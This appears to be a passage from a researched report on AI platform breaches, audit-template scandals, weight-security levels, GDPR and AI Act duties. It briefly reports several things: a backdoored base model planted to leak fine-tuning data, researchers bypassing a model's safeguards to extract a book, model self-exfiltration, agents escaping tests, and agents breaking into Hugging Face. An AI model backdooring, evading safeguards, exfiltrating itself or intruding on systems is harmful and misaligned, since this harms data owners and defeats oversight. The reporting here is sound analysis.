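In a SOC 2 report, the company being examined describes its system, and the auditor must write the tests and conclusions. deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, examined 494 draft SOC 2 reports leaked through an open Google spreadsheet. All but one contained the same sentence about security software on employees' devices. Some drafts already included the test results and the auditor's verdict but still had blanks for the customer's name, signature and description. In two test entries, someone had typed meaningless letters such as "sdf" for the company's name, and those letters appeared in drafts that looked finished.

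The Type II reports are the most telling. All 259 stated that certain controls could not be tested because nothing had happened to trigger them. According to the reports, not one of the 259 companies had a security incident, a significant change in key staff or a departing customer during the period. Suppose that each company had a 90% chance of getting through the period without a significant staff change. The chance that all 259 did so independently would be

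0.9²⁵⁹ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻¹²,

or about one in 700 billion. Even at 99% per company, it would be only 7%.

The low price also raises doubts. The writer's employer paid $6,000, down from an opening offer of $15,000, for a package of SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. Even if the whole fee had gone to the test, the testers would have earned only $30 an hour. The writer says Delve ran only an automated scan.

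Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies the accusation. Delve says that it issues no reports, that licensed auditors test the controls independently and that customers can choose their own auditor. It considers overlapping text normal because most customers adopt the same standard controls, and says the auditors supplied the templates. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, later apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* for falling short of the company's standards. He offered them free new audits and said Delve was removing some audit firms from its network and stopping any automation that involved the auditors' work. He also accused the source of the leak of buying Delve's service under false pretences to steal data and run a smear campaign.

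Standard controls can explain why the lists of controls look alike, but not why hundreds of companies had identical test results. Even if the documents were stolen, as Kaushik says, the theft would not change what they contain. His strongest defence is that they are only drafts. When deepdelver compared several drafts with the published reports, the text was the same except for an added signature, but this comparison covered only a handful of companies. deepdelver is also anonymous and openly hostile, and has admitted that their own employer adopted security policies it knew to be inaccurate. There is strong evidence that Delve generated reports from a template, but it is much less certain how often auditors did real tests and still used the identical wording.

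### The link to LiteLLM

LiteLLM, the gateway whose software attackers had poisoned that same month, advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification. According to TechInformed, TechCrunch reported on 26 March that Delve had handled the earlier certification work. DigitalToday relays that LiteLLM had hired Delve for two certifications, and that LiteLLM's technology chief announced the company would switch to Vanta, a rival of Delve, and choose its own auditor.

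The company's own announcement, Dholakia's *LiteLLM + Vanta*, promised recertification for both standards without mentioning Delve. LiteLLM's later post, *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, says the process is complete and credits an independent auditor, but doesn't give the auditor's name, which a careful customer would want after such an episode.

Nothing shows that Delve's work caused the break-in, which began with a compromised security scanner. LiteLLM blamed part of the damage on long-lived publishing credentials and an environment shared between tasks. A thorough auditor might have questioned both, but might equally have sampled other controls.

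### How an auditor's independence can fail

Auditors often work with sellers of compliance software, and in many cases this helps, because the software can collect evidence directly from a client's systems instead of through dozens of screenshots. It becomes a problem when the seller controls the auditor's income. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists arrangements that can threaten the auditor's independence, such as a seller that supplies a large share of the auditor's clients, sets the deadline, or sells the examination in a package and fixes the fee. Some contracts also forbid the auditor and the seller to disparage each other, which can keep the auditor from telling a client about a problem with the software.

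An auditor in that position who finds serious faults risks losing many future referrals. A client that only needs the report to close a sale may not mind an easy audit. The harm would fall on the client's customers, who didn't choose the auditor and can't see the work. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, at least one listed company described itself as "SOC 2 Type II audited" in filings to the US financial regulator, based on a report prepared through Delve.

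Seven weeks before the allegations appeared, Journal of Accountancy quoted Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, as saying that any five reports from some high-volume providers were "exactly the same, with a different client logo". Schellman competes with cheap auditors, but the leaked Delve drafts later showed the same pattern.

The AICPA has responded through peer review, in which accountants inspect each other's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reading one file is often not enough, because reviewers can't tell that work was copied from a template until they compare it with another file. If a reviewer sees warning signs such as implausibly short timetables, the guidance suggests comparing about five examinations. Engagements with identical risk assessments, samples and tests don't meet professional standards.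 From June 2026, AICPA staff also planned to contact reviewers of firms with SOC 2 clients before each review.

Comparing reports is a good way to detect copying, but it happens after customers have relied on them and covers only firms enrolled in peer review. Pawlicki maintains that most companies hire credible auditors. *The Delve Scandal*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq, also suggests that the alleged conduct is probably not the norm, and it partly blames buyers who accept reports without checking their scope or method. KPMG warns that when a report loses credibility, the company that paid for it bears the consequences, even though the auditor was responsible for staying independent.

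### RAND's security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, describes 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine groups, and estimates how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. Most of the break-ins at shared platforms fit into these groups. The misuse of Fireworks' internal credentials falls under the theft of existing credentials, the poisoned dataset at Hugging Face under running unauthorised code, and the LiteLLM case under attacks through suppliers. Other groups cover physical access and human intelligence, which includes bribing or threatening employees.

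The study then defines five security levels by the attacker each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
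| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

For each level, Nevo and colleagues propose measures that should roughly achieve it. They recommend keeping copies of the weights in a few closely watched systems, cutting the number of people with access and hiring outsiders to try to steal the weights. They judged level 5 unachievable at the time and thought it would probably take help from national security agencies. It would need physical limits on bandwidth, completely isolated networks for training and research, and new hardware that holds the weights and only answers requests. The sealed module that Gekker and colleagues proposed is hardware of this kind. Nevo and colleagues advised starting work on these measures at once because it could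 take about five years.

A company can hold every certificate in the earlier table and still not know which of these levels it meets. It can also overestimate its level, because the levels, unlike the certificates, have no accredited auditors to confirm them. Outside testers can prove that a company falls short by stealing the weights, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it meets the level, because the testers may have had less time and money than a state. The benchmarks rest on expert judgement, and Lahav co-founded the security-testing company Irregular.

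Developers have nevertheless adopted the scale as a shared reference. Since 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework has recommended protection at roughly RAND's levels 2 to 4, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities are. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in early 2026, it cited level 5 as an example of something a company can't achieve alone. Anthropic says its controls aren't meant to stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders, so it is aiming for about level 3, but without protection against some of the insiders that level 3 should stop.

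RAND designed the levels for developers with very valuable weights, and the insurer needs something more modest. The group that Fireworks blames is after money, which would make it a level 3 attacker at most. But RAND's measures protect weights, and a platform could guard its weights well while leaving keys in the environment variables of evaluation jobs. Level 5 is also nearly impossible for a shared platform to meet, because its customers need to upload files, start training jobs and download their adapters over the internet.

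### Whether certified companies suffer fewer breaches

The best-known figure comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government programme that certifies that a company has five basic technical protections, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. The government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. This suggests that simple protections help against common attacks. The figure can't be applied to SOC 2 or the ISO standards, which leave the choice of controls largely to the company. It also probably overstates the effect of the certificate, because careful companies are more likely to apply for one.

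Detection can distort such comparisons in the other direction. The number of breaches that a group of companies reports depends on how many occur and how many the companies notice:

reported rate = actual rate × share noticed.

Certification can appear to make security worse if certified companies suffer fewer breaches but notice a larger share of them. Suppose 4% of certified companies suffer a breach each year and 90% of those notice it, while 6% of uncertified companies suffer one and half of those notice. The certified group would report breaches at a rate of 3.6% and the uncertified group at 3%, even though the certified group's actual breach rate is a third lower.

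A fair study would follow similar companies before and after certification and count only breaches of systems within the certificate's scope. This would be hard to do for AI platforms because there are few of them, the SOC 2 reports that define the scope are confidential, and most platforms a customer would consider have the same certificates. A study that took the leaked Delve reports at face value would also record 259 companies without a single security incident.

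## Duties under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, so it applies to the insurer's claims letters wherever copies are stored. If the insurer is based in the EU, it remains responsible for the letters even when an intruder takes them from a certified American platform. The United States has no general law of this kind, but every state requires companies to tell residents when someone has stolen certain types of data about them.

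### Controllers, processors and sub-processors

The people who wrote the letters are data subjects, and so is anyone who types a question into a company's chatbot. The insurer is the controller because it decides why and how to use their data. Fireworks AI is a processor because it trains and runs the adapter on the insurer's instructions. The cloud company that rents machines to Fireworks is a sub-processor.

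These roles depend on what a company does with the data, whatever the contract calls it. Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides for itself what to use the data for becomes a controller for that use. This would happen if a platform trained its own models on the insurer's letters. A platform is also the controller of the records it keeps for its own business, such as the names and addresses of the people it bills. Its role is less clear for prompts it stores to detect abuse. It keeps them partly to protect itself, which suggests it is a controller, but it can argue that abuse checks are part of the service the customer ordered.

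The chain can also be longer. If a company's staff write in Notion, the company is normally the controller of what they write and Notion is its processor. Fireworks was Notion's sub-processor, and a cloud company was below Fireworks in the chain.

### Contracts and security

Article 28 of the GDPR allows a controller to use only processors that offer "sufficient guarantees" of protection. The contract between them must require the processor to follow the controller's documented instructions, keep the data confidential and secure, help the controller meet its own duties, and delete or return the data when the service ends. It must also allow the controller to carry out inspections. A SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate can help a platform show that it offers sufficient guarantees, but the GDPR gives formal weight only to certifications approved under its own rules.

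A processor needs the controller's written permission to bring in a sub-processor. Platforms usually get a general permission and then announce changes, which customers can object to. The platform must pass its data protection duties on to each sub-processor, and it remains fully liable to the customer if a sub-processor fails to meet them. If the insurer's letters had been on the development machines that intruders reached through Fireworks' cloud provider on 24 October, the insurer could have held Fireworks responsible without a contract with the provider.

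Article 32 requires both controllers and processors to provide security appropriate to the risk, taking account of the state of the art and the cost. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a theft does not by itself prove that the security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove its measures were appropriate. The insurer would therefore need records showing why it chose the platform and what it checked.

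### When the 72 hours start

A personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to personal data being lost, altered, or disclosed or accessed without authorisation. Unauthorised access alone counts, so a company can't wait for proof that someone copied the files. Under Article 33, the controller has 72 hours to notify its data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A later notification must explain the delay.

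The period for reporting a breach starts when the controller becomes aware of it. Under Guidelines 9/2022 from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, a controller is aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that an incident has compromised personal data. The controller may investigate briefly before that point. When the breach happens at a processor, the controller counts as aware once the processor has told it.

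| Who | Must tell | Time limit | Starts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company (sub-processor) | The platform | Without undue delay | The cloud company becomes aware |
| Platform (processor) | The customer | Without undue delay | The platform becomes aware |
| Customer (controller) | The data protection authority | 72 hours where feasible | The customer becomes aware, usually through the platform |
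| Customer (controller) | The people affected, if the risk to them is high | Without undue delay | The customer becomes aware |
| Platform, for its own billing records | The data protection authority | 72 hours where feasible | The platform becomes aware |

The known victims of the theft from Uber are in the United States, but the dates show how the European rule would work. Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials on 6 October and told Uber on Friday, 9 October. If that message made Uber reasonably certain that personal data was involved, the 72 hours would have ended on Monday, 12 October. If Uber became certain only when its investigation confirmed this on 13 October, it would have had until 16 October. Article 33 lets a company report in stages, so the safer course is to notify by the earlier deadline and add details later.

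Only the controller's report has a deadline in hours. Each company's duty starts when it becomes aware of the breach, so delays along the chain add up. If the intruders took Notion's transcripts in the second break-in, on 24 October, 16 days passed before Notion wrote to affected customers on 9 November. European companies among them could have had until 12 November to notify an authority. A customer can shorten this delay with a contract that requires the platform to report suspected breaches within, for example, 24 hours.

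The insurer would probably have to notify its claimants as well, because letters about injuries contain health data and their theft is likely to create a high risk to them. Article 34 makes an exception for data that the thief can't read, such as encrypted files, but it wouldn't cover letters that an intruder read with valid credentials.

### Proposed changes to the deadline

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed longer deadlines for reporting data breaches and fewer required reports, as part of its Digital Omnibus package of amendments. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Council's position would give controllers 96 hours to report a breach to the authority, and would require a report only if the breach is likely to cause a high risk. Reports would go through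 a national contact point that also accepts reports under other EU laws.

None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text and that the European Parliament is expected to adopt its own position in February. The institutions will then negotiate. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) stresses that no existing obligation has changed, so companies that already allow themselves 96 hours risk reporting late.

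The higher threshold would probably matter more than the extra day. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that it would match the existing threshold for telling the people affected. At present, a company that judges the risk to be real but not high tells only the authority, which can question that judgement. Under the proposal, the company would not have to tell anyone outside it about such a breach. The EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor still supported both changes in February, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026). They expected the changes to save a lot of administrative work without weakening protection.

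### Do weights contain personal data?

A thief who copies only the insurer's adapter gets a file of numbers, and the theft is a personal data breach if those numbers contain personal data. The EDPB addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of the Irish authority.

The opinion rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Such a model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data:

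1. that someone could extract personal data about that person directly from the model, including by statistical methods
2. that someone could obtain such data through the model's answers, intentionally or not

Authorities have to consider all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to extract personal data from the model, given the cost, time and available technology. They also look at how the developer selected and cleaned the data and trained the model, and whether it tested the model against known attacks. Because "anyone else" can include outsiders who were never supposed to have the model, a developer can't rely entirely on a filter that blocks personal data in answers. Someone who has stolen the weights can run the model without the filter.

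Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into tokens and adjusts the weights to reflect how tokens relate across many examples, so no part of the model holds a record about a particular person. The authority accepted that a model's answer can contain personal data, and that the GDPR then applies to the answer. It considered that attacks to extract training data generally require too much effort to change the model's legal status. On this view, stealing the weights alone would not be a personal data breach.

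The argument about tokens is weaker than the one about effort. A compressed file doesn't store readable names either, but it contains personal data if a program can restore them. Courts have disagreed on a similar point in copyright law. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. A week earlier, London's High Court had ruled that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it didn't store the pictures used to train it. Neither decision settles whether a model contains personal data, and the answer may depend on how much of its training data a particular model can reproduce.

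### How much training text researchers have recovered

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that each model would continue with exactly the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had a more than 50% chance of doing so for 42% of the first Harry Potter book. The researchers also found that the largest models had not memorised most of the books tested.

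Filters don't reliably prevent this. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026) tested commercial models accessible only through prompts. After bypassing the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the researchers recovered 95.8% of the same Harry Potter book almost word for word. They recovered only 4% from GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue.

These results refute a general claim that weights can't contain text, but they are weaker evidence about private people's data. Passages from Harry Potter appear in many places online, and models memorise repeated text far more readily. A private person's single forum post may leave no recoverable trace in a large base model, so the Hamburg view is more plausible for such data.

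Fine-tuning is different because the dataset is small and the model often goes through it several times. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what a dishonest publisher of a base model could recover. They first trained the base model to repeat questions from its training data when given a special instruction. Another party, unaware of this hidden behaviour, then fine-tuned the model on private data, and the researchers prompted the fine-tuned model. They recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private questions exactly in realistic conditions, and 94.9% in more favourable ones. A thief who steals an adapter for a base model without the hidden behaviour wouldn't have this advantage.

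An adapter has enough room for a small dataset. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which they could learn only by memorising, and measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. The insurer's 0.55 GB adapter has about 275 million parameters at 2 bytes each. If the same figure applied to adapters, which the researchers didn't test, it could hold

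275,000,000 × 3.6 bits ≈ 990 million bits ≈ 124 MB.

Five thousand letters with their replies, at 4 KB per pair, take only 20 MB. The insurer therefore can't argue that the letters wouldn't fit in the adapter, although the adapter's capacity doesn't show what it memorised.

### Applying the test to the insurer's adapter

The insurer trained its adapter on messages from customers and the answers of its staff, as a company would for any customer support model. Suppose each of 5,000 customers had just a one in 1,000 chance of having personal data that someone could extract. On average, data about five customers would then be recoverable. If the chances were independent, the probability that nobody's data was recoverable would be

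0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

The EDPB's test applies to every person, so a low average is not enough.

The insurer could measure the risk by planting fake details in the training letters. Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced this method in *The Secret Sharer* (2019). For example, the insurer adds a letter with an invented claim number of nine random digits. After training, it compares how likely the model considers that number with how likely it considers the other possible numbers. The exposure is

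log₂(number of possibilities) − log₂(rank of the planted number).

If there are a billion possible numbers, a planted number that ranks first has an exposure of about 30 bits, while one the model hasn't memorised typically scores around 1 bit. A high score would show that the adapter fails the test for at least this kind of detail, but a low score is less conclusive because a thief may try a better attack.

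Before training, the insurer could replace names, addresses and claim numbers with invented ones. It could also use differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single example can influence the model, usually by adding random noise. Google detected no memorisation when it tested VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model it trained this way in 2025. VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, but that lower performance might be acceptable for a model that only drafts routine letters.

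Without such measures or tests, the insurer should treat its adapter as personal data and its theft as a breach. Whether it must also write to customers depends on what a thief could extract from the adapter. If the insurer deleted the letters after training to reduce the risk of theft, it needs a separate record of whose letters it used. The adapter's legal status hardly matters if the thief also took the letters.

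### Notion's transcripts without names

Most of the Notion chat transcripts exposed at Fireworks had no labels identifying their authors, and Notion calls them "unattributable". But Notion contacted the affected customers and lets them retrieve the exposed transcripts in their own workspaces. Presumably it matched the text of the unlabelled chats with its own records, so they were not anonymous to Notion, even if a thief couldn't repeat the matching.

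Under the GDPR, information is anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Removing labels doesn't make a text anonymous if it contains a name, or describes a job and an illness that fit only one person. In 2006, AOL published 20 million web searches with numbers in place of user names, and reporters from The New York Times soon identified one user from her searches. AOL's numbers linked each person's searches, whereas the unlabelled transcripts at Notion don't show which chats have the same author, so they are harder to trace unless a single chat reveals enough to identify someone.

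Language models have made it easier to identify people from what they write or say. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka et al., 2026) describes a system that matches writing under a pseudonym to known people. In one test, it found up to 68% of the correct matches, and nine in ten of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none. The researchers also identified some participants in published interview transcripts. Those interviews were about people's work, which probably made the participants easier to identify than the people in many ordinary chats.

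The same text can be personal data for one company and not for another. An EU banking authority had replaced the names on shareholders' comments with codes and given the comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that such comments are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who can't identify the writers, although they remain so for the authority, which holds the key to the codes. The Council's version of the Digital Omnibus would write a similar rule into the GDPR, but Cornelißen notes that processors would stay covered in every case. Fireworks therefore couldn't have avoided its duties by showing that it didn't know who had written Notion's chats.

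Companies can still notify people when they don't know exactly whose data the thief has. A report to the authority can give approximate numbers. Article 34 allows a public announcement when contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, and under Article 11 a controller need not collect extra information just to identify people. Notion could contact the companies whose workspaces were affected, and those companies could warn their staff. Someone mentioned in a colleague's chat might not be told unless the company reads the transcripts, which would expose the text to another reader.

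American state laws would often require no notice of a breach, because they generally list the particular combinations of data that trigger it, such as a name with a driver's licence number or a user name with its password. A chat about a divorce can be deeply private without containing any of these.

### Uber's notices to US states

The licence data taken from Uber clearly falls under these laws, which divide responsibility much as the GDPR does. The company that owns the data must notify residents, while a company that only holds it must notify the owner. California requires the holder to do this "immediately" after discovering the breach. Fireworks took three days to tell Uber, but it may not have known at first that the intruders had reached Uber's data.

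Claims Journal reports that Uber dated its notice 10 November and included instructions for residents of New York, Maryland, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and the District of Columbia. That date was 34 days after the intruders read the data on 7 October, 32 days after Fireworks' warning and 28 days after Uber's investigation confirmed on 13 October that personal information was affected.

The early counts for Rhode Island, Massachusetts and South Carolina come from EconoTimes' *Uber Leaves Total Number Affected Unknown in Driver License Breach* (2026), and the Iowa figure comes from Lilly.

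| State | Residents affected | Deadline for telling residents |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | 3,430 | No fixed number of days |
| Iowa | 2,999 | No fixed number of days |
| Massachusetts | 2,567 | No fixed number of days |
| Rhode Island | 1,873 | 45 days after confirming the breach |
| California | Not disclosed | 30 days after discovering or hearing of the breach |
| New York | Not in these reports | 30 days after discovering the breach |
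| Maryland | Not in these reports | 45 days after discovering or hearing of the breach |

The four published counts total 10,869 people, about 7% of the 149,346 affected nationwide. States that set no deadline in days require notice without unreasonable delay.

Uber met the 45-day limits, but whether it met the 30-day limits depends on when the period began. If it began on 13 October, Uber gave notice with two days left. If it began with Fireworks' warning on 9 October, it ended on Sunday, 8 November, and the notice was late even if the deadline moved to Monday. California allows extra time to establish the scope of a breach, which might excuse the delay. New York removed a similar exception in 2024, so Uber would have to argue there that it discovered the breach only on 13 October.

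California also requires companies to send its attorney general a sample of any breach notice that goes to more than 500 residents. The attorney general publishes these samples, so a platform's customers can sometimes learn of a breach at the platform from another customer's notice. Uber's California notice, however, didn't name Fireworks.

Uber took much longer than a month to disclose an earlier breach. In November 2016 it learned that hackers had taken the licence details of about 600,000 drivers, and it told them a year later. The Alaska Attorney General (2018) announced that Uber would pay $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia over that delay.

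### Lawsuits and fines

Michal Komorski, a former Uber driver from Illinois, sued Fireworks in a federal court in California on 17 November 2026. He wants to represent everyone in the United States whose licence data the intruders accessed (Bot Mutiny, *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach*, 2026). He accuses Fireworks of negligence and of profiting unfairly, and asks for damages, better security and paid credit monitoring. These are allegations, and the case can proceed for the other drivers only if the court approves the class.

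The dispute may depend on who controlled the storage. Komorski alleges that Fireworks was responsible for access to it, and cites Uber's explanation that no alarm went off because Fireworks had validated the credentials and permitted the data flows. But other accounts of the breach say that Uber's own security team managed the environment. If so, Fireworks can argue that Uber should have limited what its credentials could access. Komorski also has no contract with Fireworks, so the court would have to accept that a supplier owes a duty of care to its customer's drivers.

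Showing harm could be difficult too, since Uber had found no misuse of the data by 10 November. The US Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a risk of future harm alone is not enough to claim damages in federal court. Komorski brings a claim under an Illinois law on driver's licence data that provides for at least $250 per violation, or $250,000 for every 1,000 people with one violation each. The law restricts how businesses use and disclose licence data, and Fireworks will probably answer that having data stolen is not disclosing it. EU law is more favourable to victims on proving harm. In the Bulgarian case, the Court of Justice held that a well-founded fear of misuse can itself be damage for which a person may claim compensation.

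After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the intrusion violated California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Komorski's suit, by contrast, targets a company for failing to keep intruders out.

Regulators can also fine a supplier directly. In March 2025 Britain's data protection authority fined Advanced, a software supplier to the health service, £3.07 million for security failures that exposed the data of 79,404 people. It was the authority's first fine on a processor. Advanced is not an AI company, but processors have nearly the same security duties under British law as under the GDPR.

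Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for failing to notify it of a breach in March 2023, when a software error showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The news coverage of the Fireworks break-ins up to late November doesn't mention a fine or a formal investigation by any data protection authority.

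## Duties under AI-specific law

Data protection law covers the people in the insurer's letters, but not a stolen model that contains no personal data. AI-specific laws, such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, could fill this gap. The AI Act's preamble lists model theft among the dangers, but only for the most advanced models. The company that provides the model has the duty to prevent theft, even if the weights are stored on someone else's platform.

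### Which EU rules apply in December 2026

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and for high-risk systems. High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products and applications in sensitive areas such as recruitment and credit scoring. The insurer's base model is a general-purpose model, but a program that used it to decide who gets a loan would be a high-risk system.

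The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026.

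The postponement is part of the same Digital Omnibus package as the proposed 96-hour deadline for data breaches, but the AI part is already law. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June. One reason for the postponement was that European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to show they comply.

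### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning risk that comes from capabilities at the level of the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU. *Article 55*, a copy of the text published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, lists four duties: providers must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

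The article doesn't define "adequate", but the European Commission's *Recital 115*, which reproduces a passage from the preamble, gives some guidance. Protection should take account of accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and model theft, and providers could achieve it by securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals don't create duties themselves.

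The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the operations needed is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore reaches the threshold after

10²⁵ / (6 × 70,000,000,000) ≈ 24 trillion tokens.

The experts who led drafting of the EU's code of practice for such models assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to update the threshold so that the duties stay limited to the most advanced models.

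It is less clear whether Article 55 protects an unreleased model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so a checkpoint stolen halfway through training could be excluded. But under the recital, protection should cover a model's entire life "if appropriate". The same uncertainty affects AI agents that break out of a test, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

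### Security under the Code of Practice

Providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains more specific commitments than the Act. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance, but a provider that doesn't follow it has to find another way to show the Commission that it complies.

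A signatory first sets a security goal by naming the attackers its measures should keep out. The goal must include insiders and groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. These attackers are nearly the same as those in RAND's security level 3. The minimum therefore covers a financially motivated group like the one Fireworks AI blames for its break-ins. A signatory that expects attacks from states must add them to its goal.

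The Code then lists measures for reaching the goal. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, those for insider threats include background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unreleased weights. Signatories must also train people to recognise insider threats, and must run models in sandboxes to reduce the risk that a model copies itself out. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. Before putting a model on the market, it describes its security goal and measures in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office normally gets this report unredacted, including details that companies remove from their public versions.

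The Code's security commitment exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is presumably because a thief gains no dangerous capability by stealing a model weaker than what is already available. The owner may still lose a product it spent years developing, but the Code isn't meant to protect commercial secrets for their own sake. A closed model can also become exempt as soon as another company releases a more capable one with open weights.

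The exemption removes only the commitment in the Code. Article 55 has no matching exception, so a provider whose model still counts as having systemic risk would have to protect it adequately. The Commission might, however, accept less protection for a model that adds little to what is already public.

### Reporting stolen weights

Signatories also promise to report serious incidents to the AI Office. A serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights", requires a first report within five days. The Code defines this exfiltration as access to the weights or associated assets, or their transfer from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised person. Because access alone counts, a company in the position of Fireworks' customers couldn't wait for proof of copying before reporting.

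Reporting a theft of weights is the safer course, although it is arguable whether the deadline applies. The deadline covers breaches that the "involvement" of a signatory's model has led to, and a signatory could argue that when a burglar copies weights from a server, the model is stolen but does not cause the theft. However, that reading would make the definition's mention of unauthorised people unnecessary.

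The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the signatory's response, as far as the signatory knows them. It isn't an admission of wrongdoing. The signatory then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

The five days start when the signatory learns that its model is involved, which can be long after a break-in at its supplier. Suppose a signatory had been training a model at Fireworks and intruders had reached its checkpoint in the first break-in. If the signatory first heard of this from Fireworks' update of 9 November, its report would have been due on 14 November, 39 days after Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials. The Code sets no deadline for the platform to warn the signatory, because only model providers sign the Code. A signatory can set such a deadline in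 its contract with the platform.

### Articles 15 and 73 on high-risk systems

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and is mainly concerned with tampering. Systems must resist outsiders' attempts "to alter their use, outputs or performance" (European Commission, *Article 15*), but copying an adapter alters none of these. The article also lists attacks that providers should guard against where appropriate, including the poisoning of training data and "confidentiality attacks", a term that usually refers to extracting private information from a model. A provider could reasonably read this term as covering stolen weights, but the article doesn't mention them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in the security provisions for both high-risk systems and general-purpose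 models.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority where the incident happened, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died. It is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, meaning one that harms people's collective interests in several member states. A provider may send an incomplete report first. After reporting, it must investigate, and it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause until it has told the authorities.

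The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the article's start date. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and most rules for those don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so it probably has little practical effect yet.

### Is data theft a serious incident?

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

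1. someone's death or serious harm to their health
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
3. a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
4. serious harm to property or the environment

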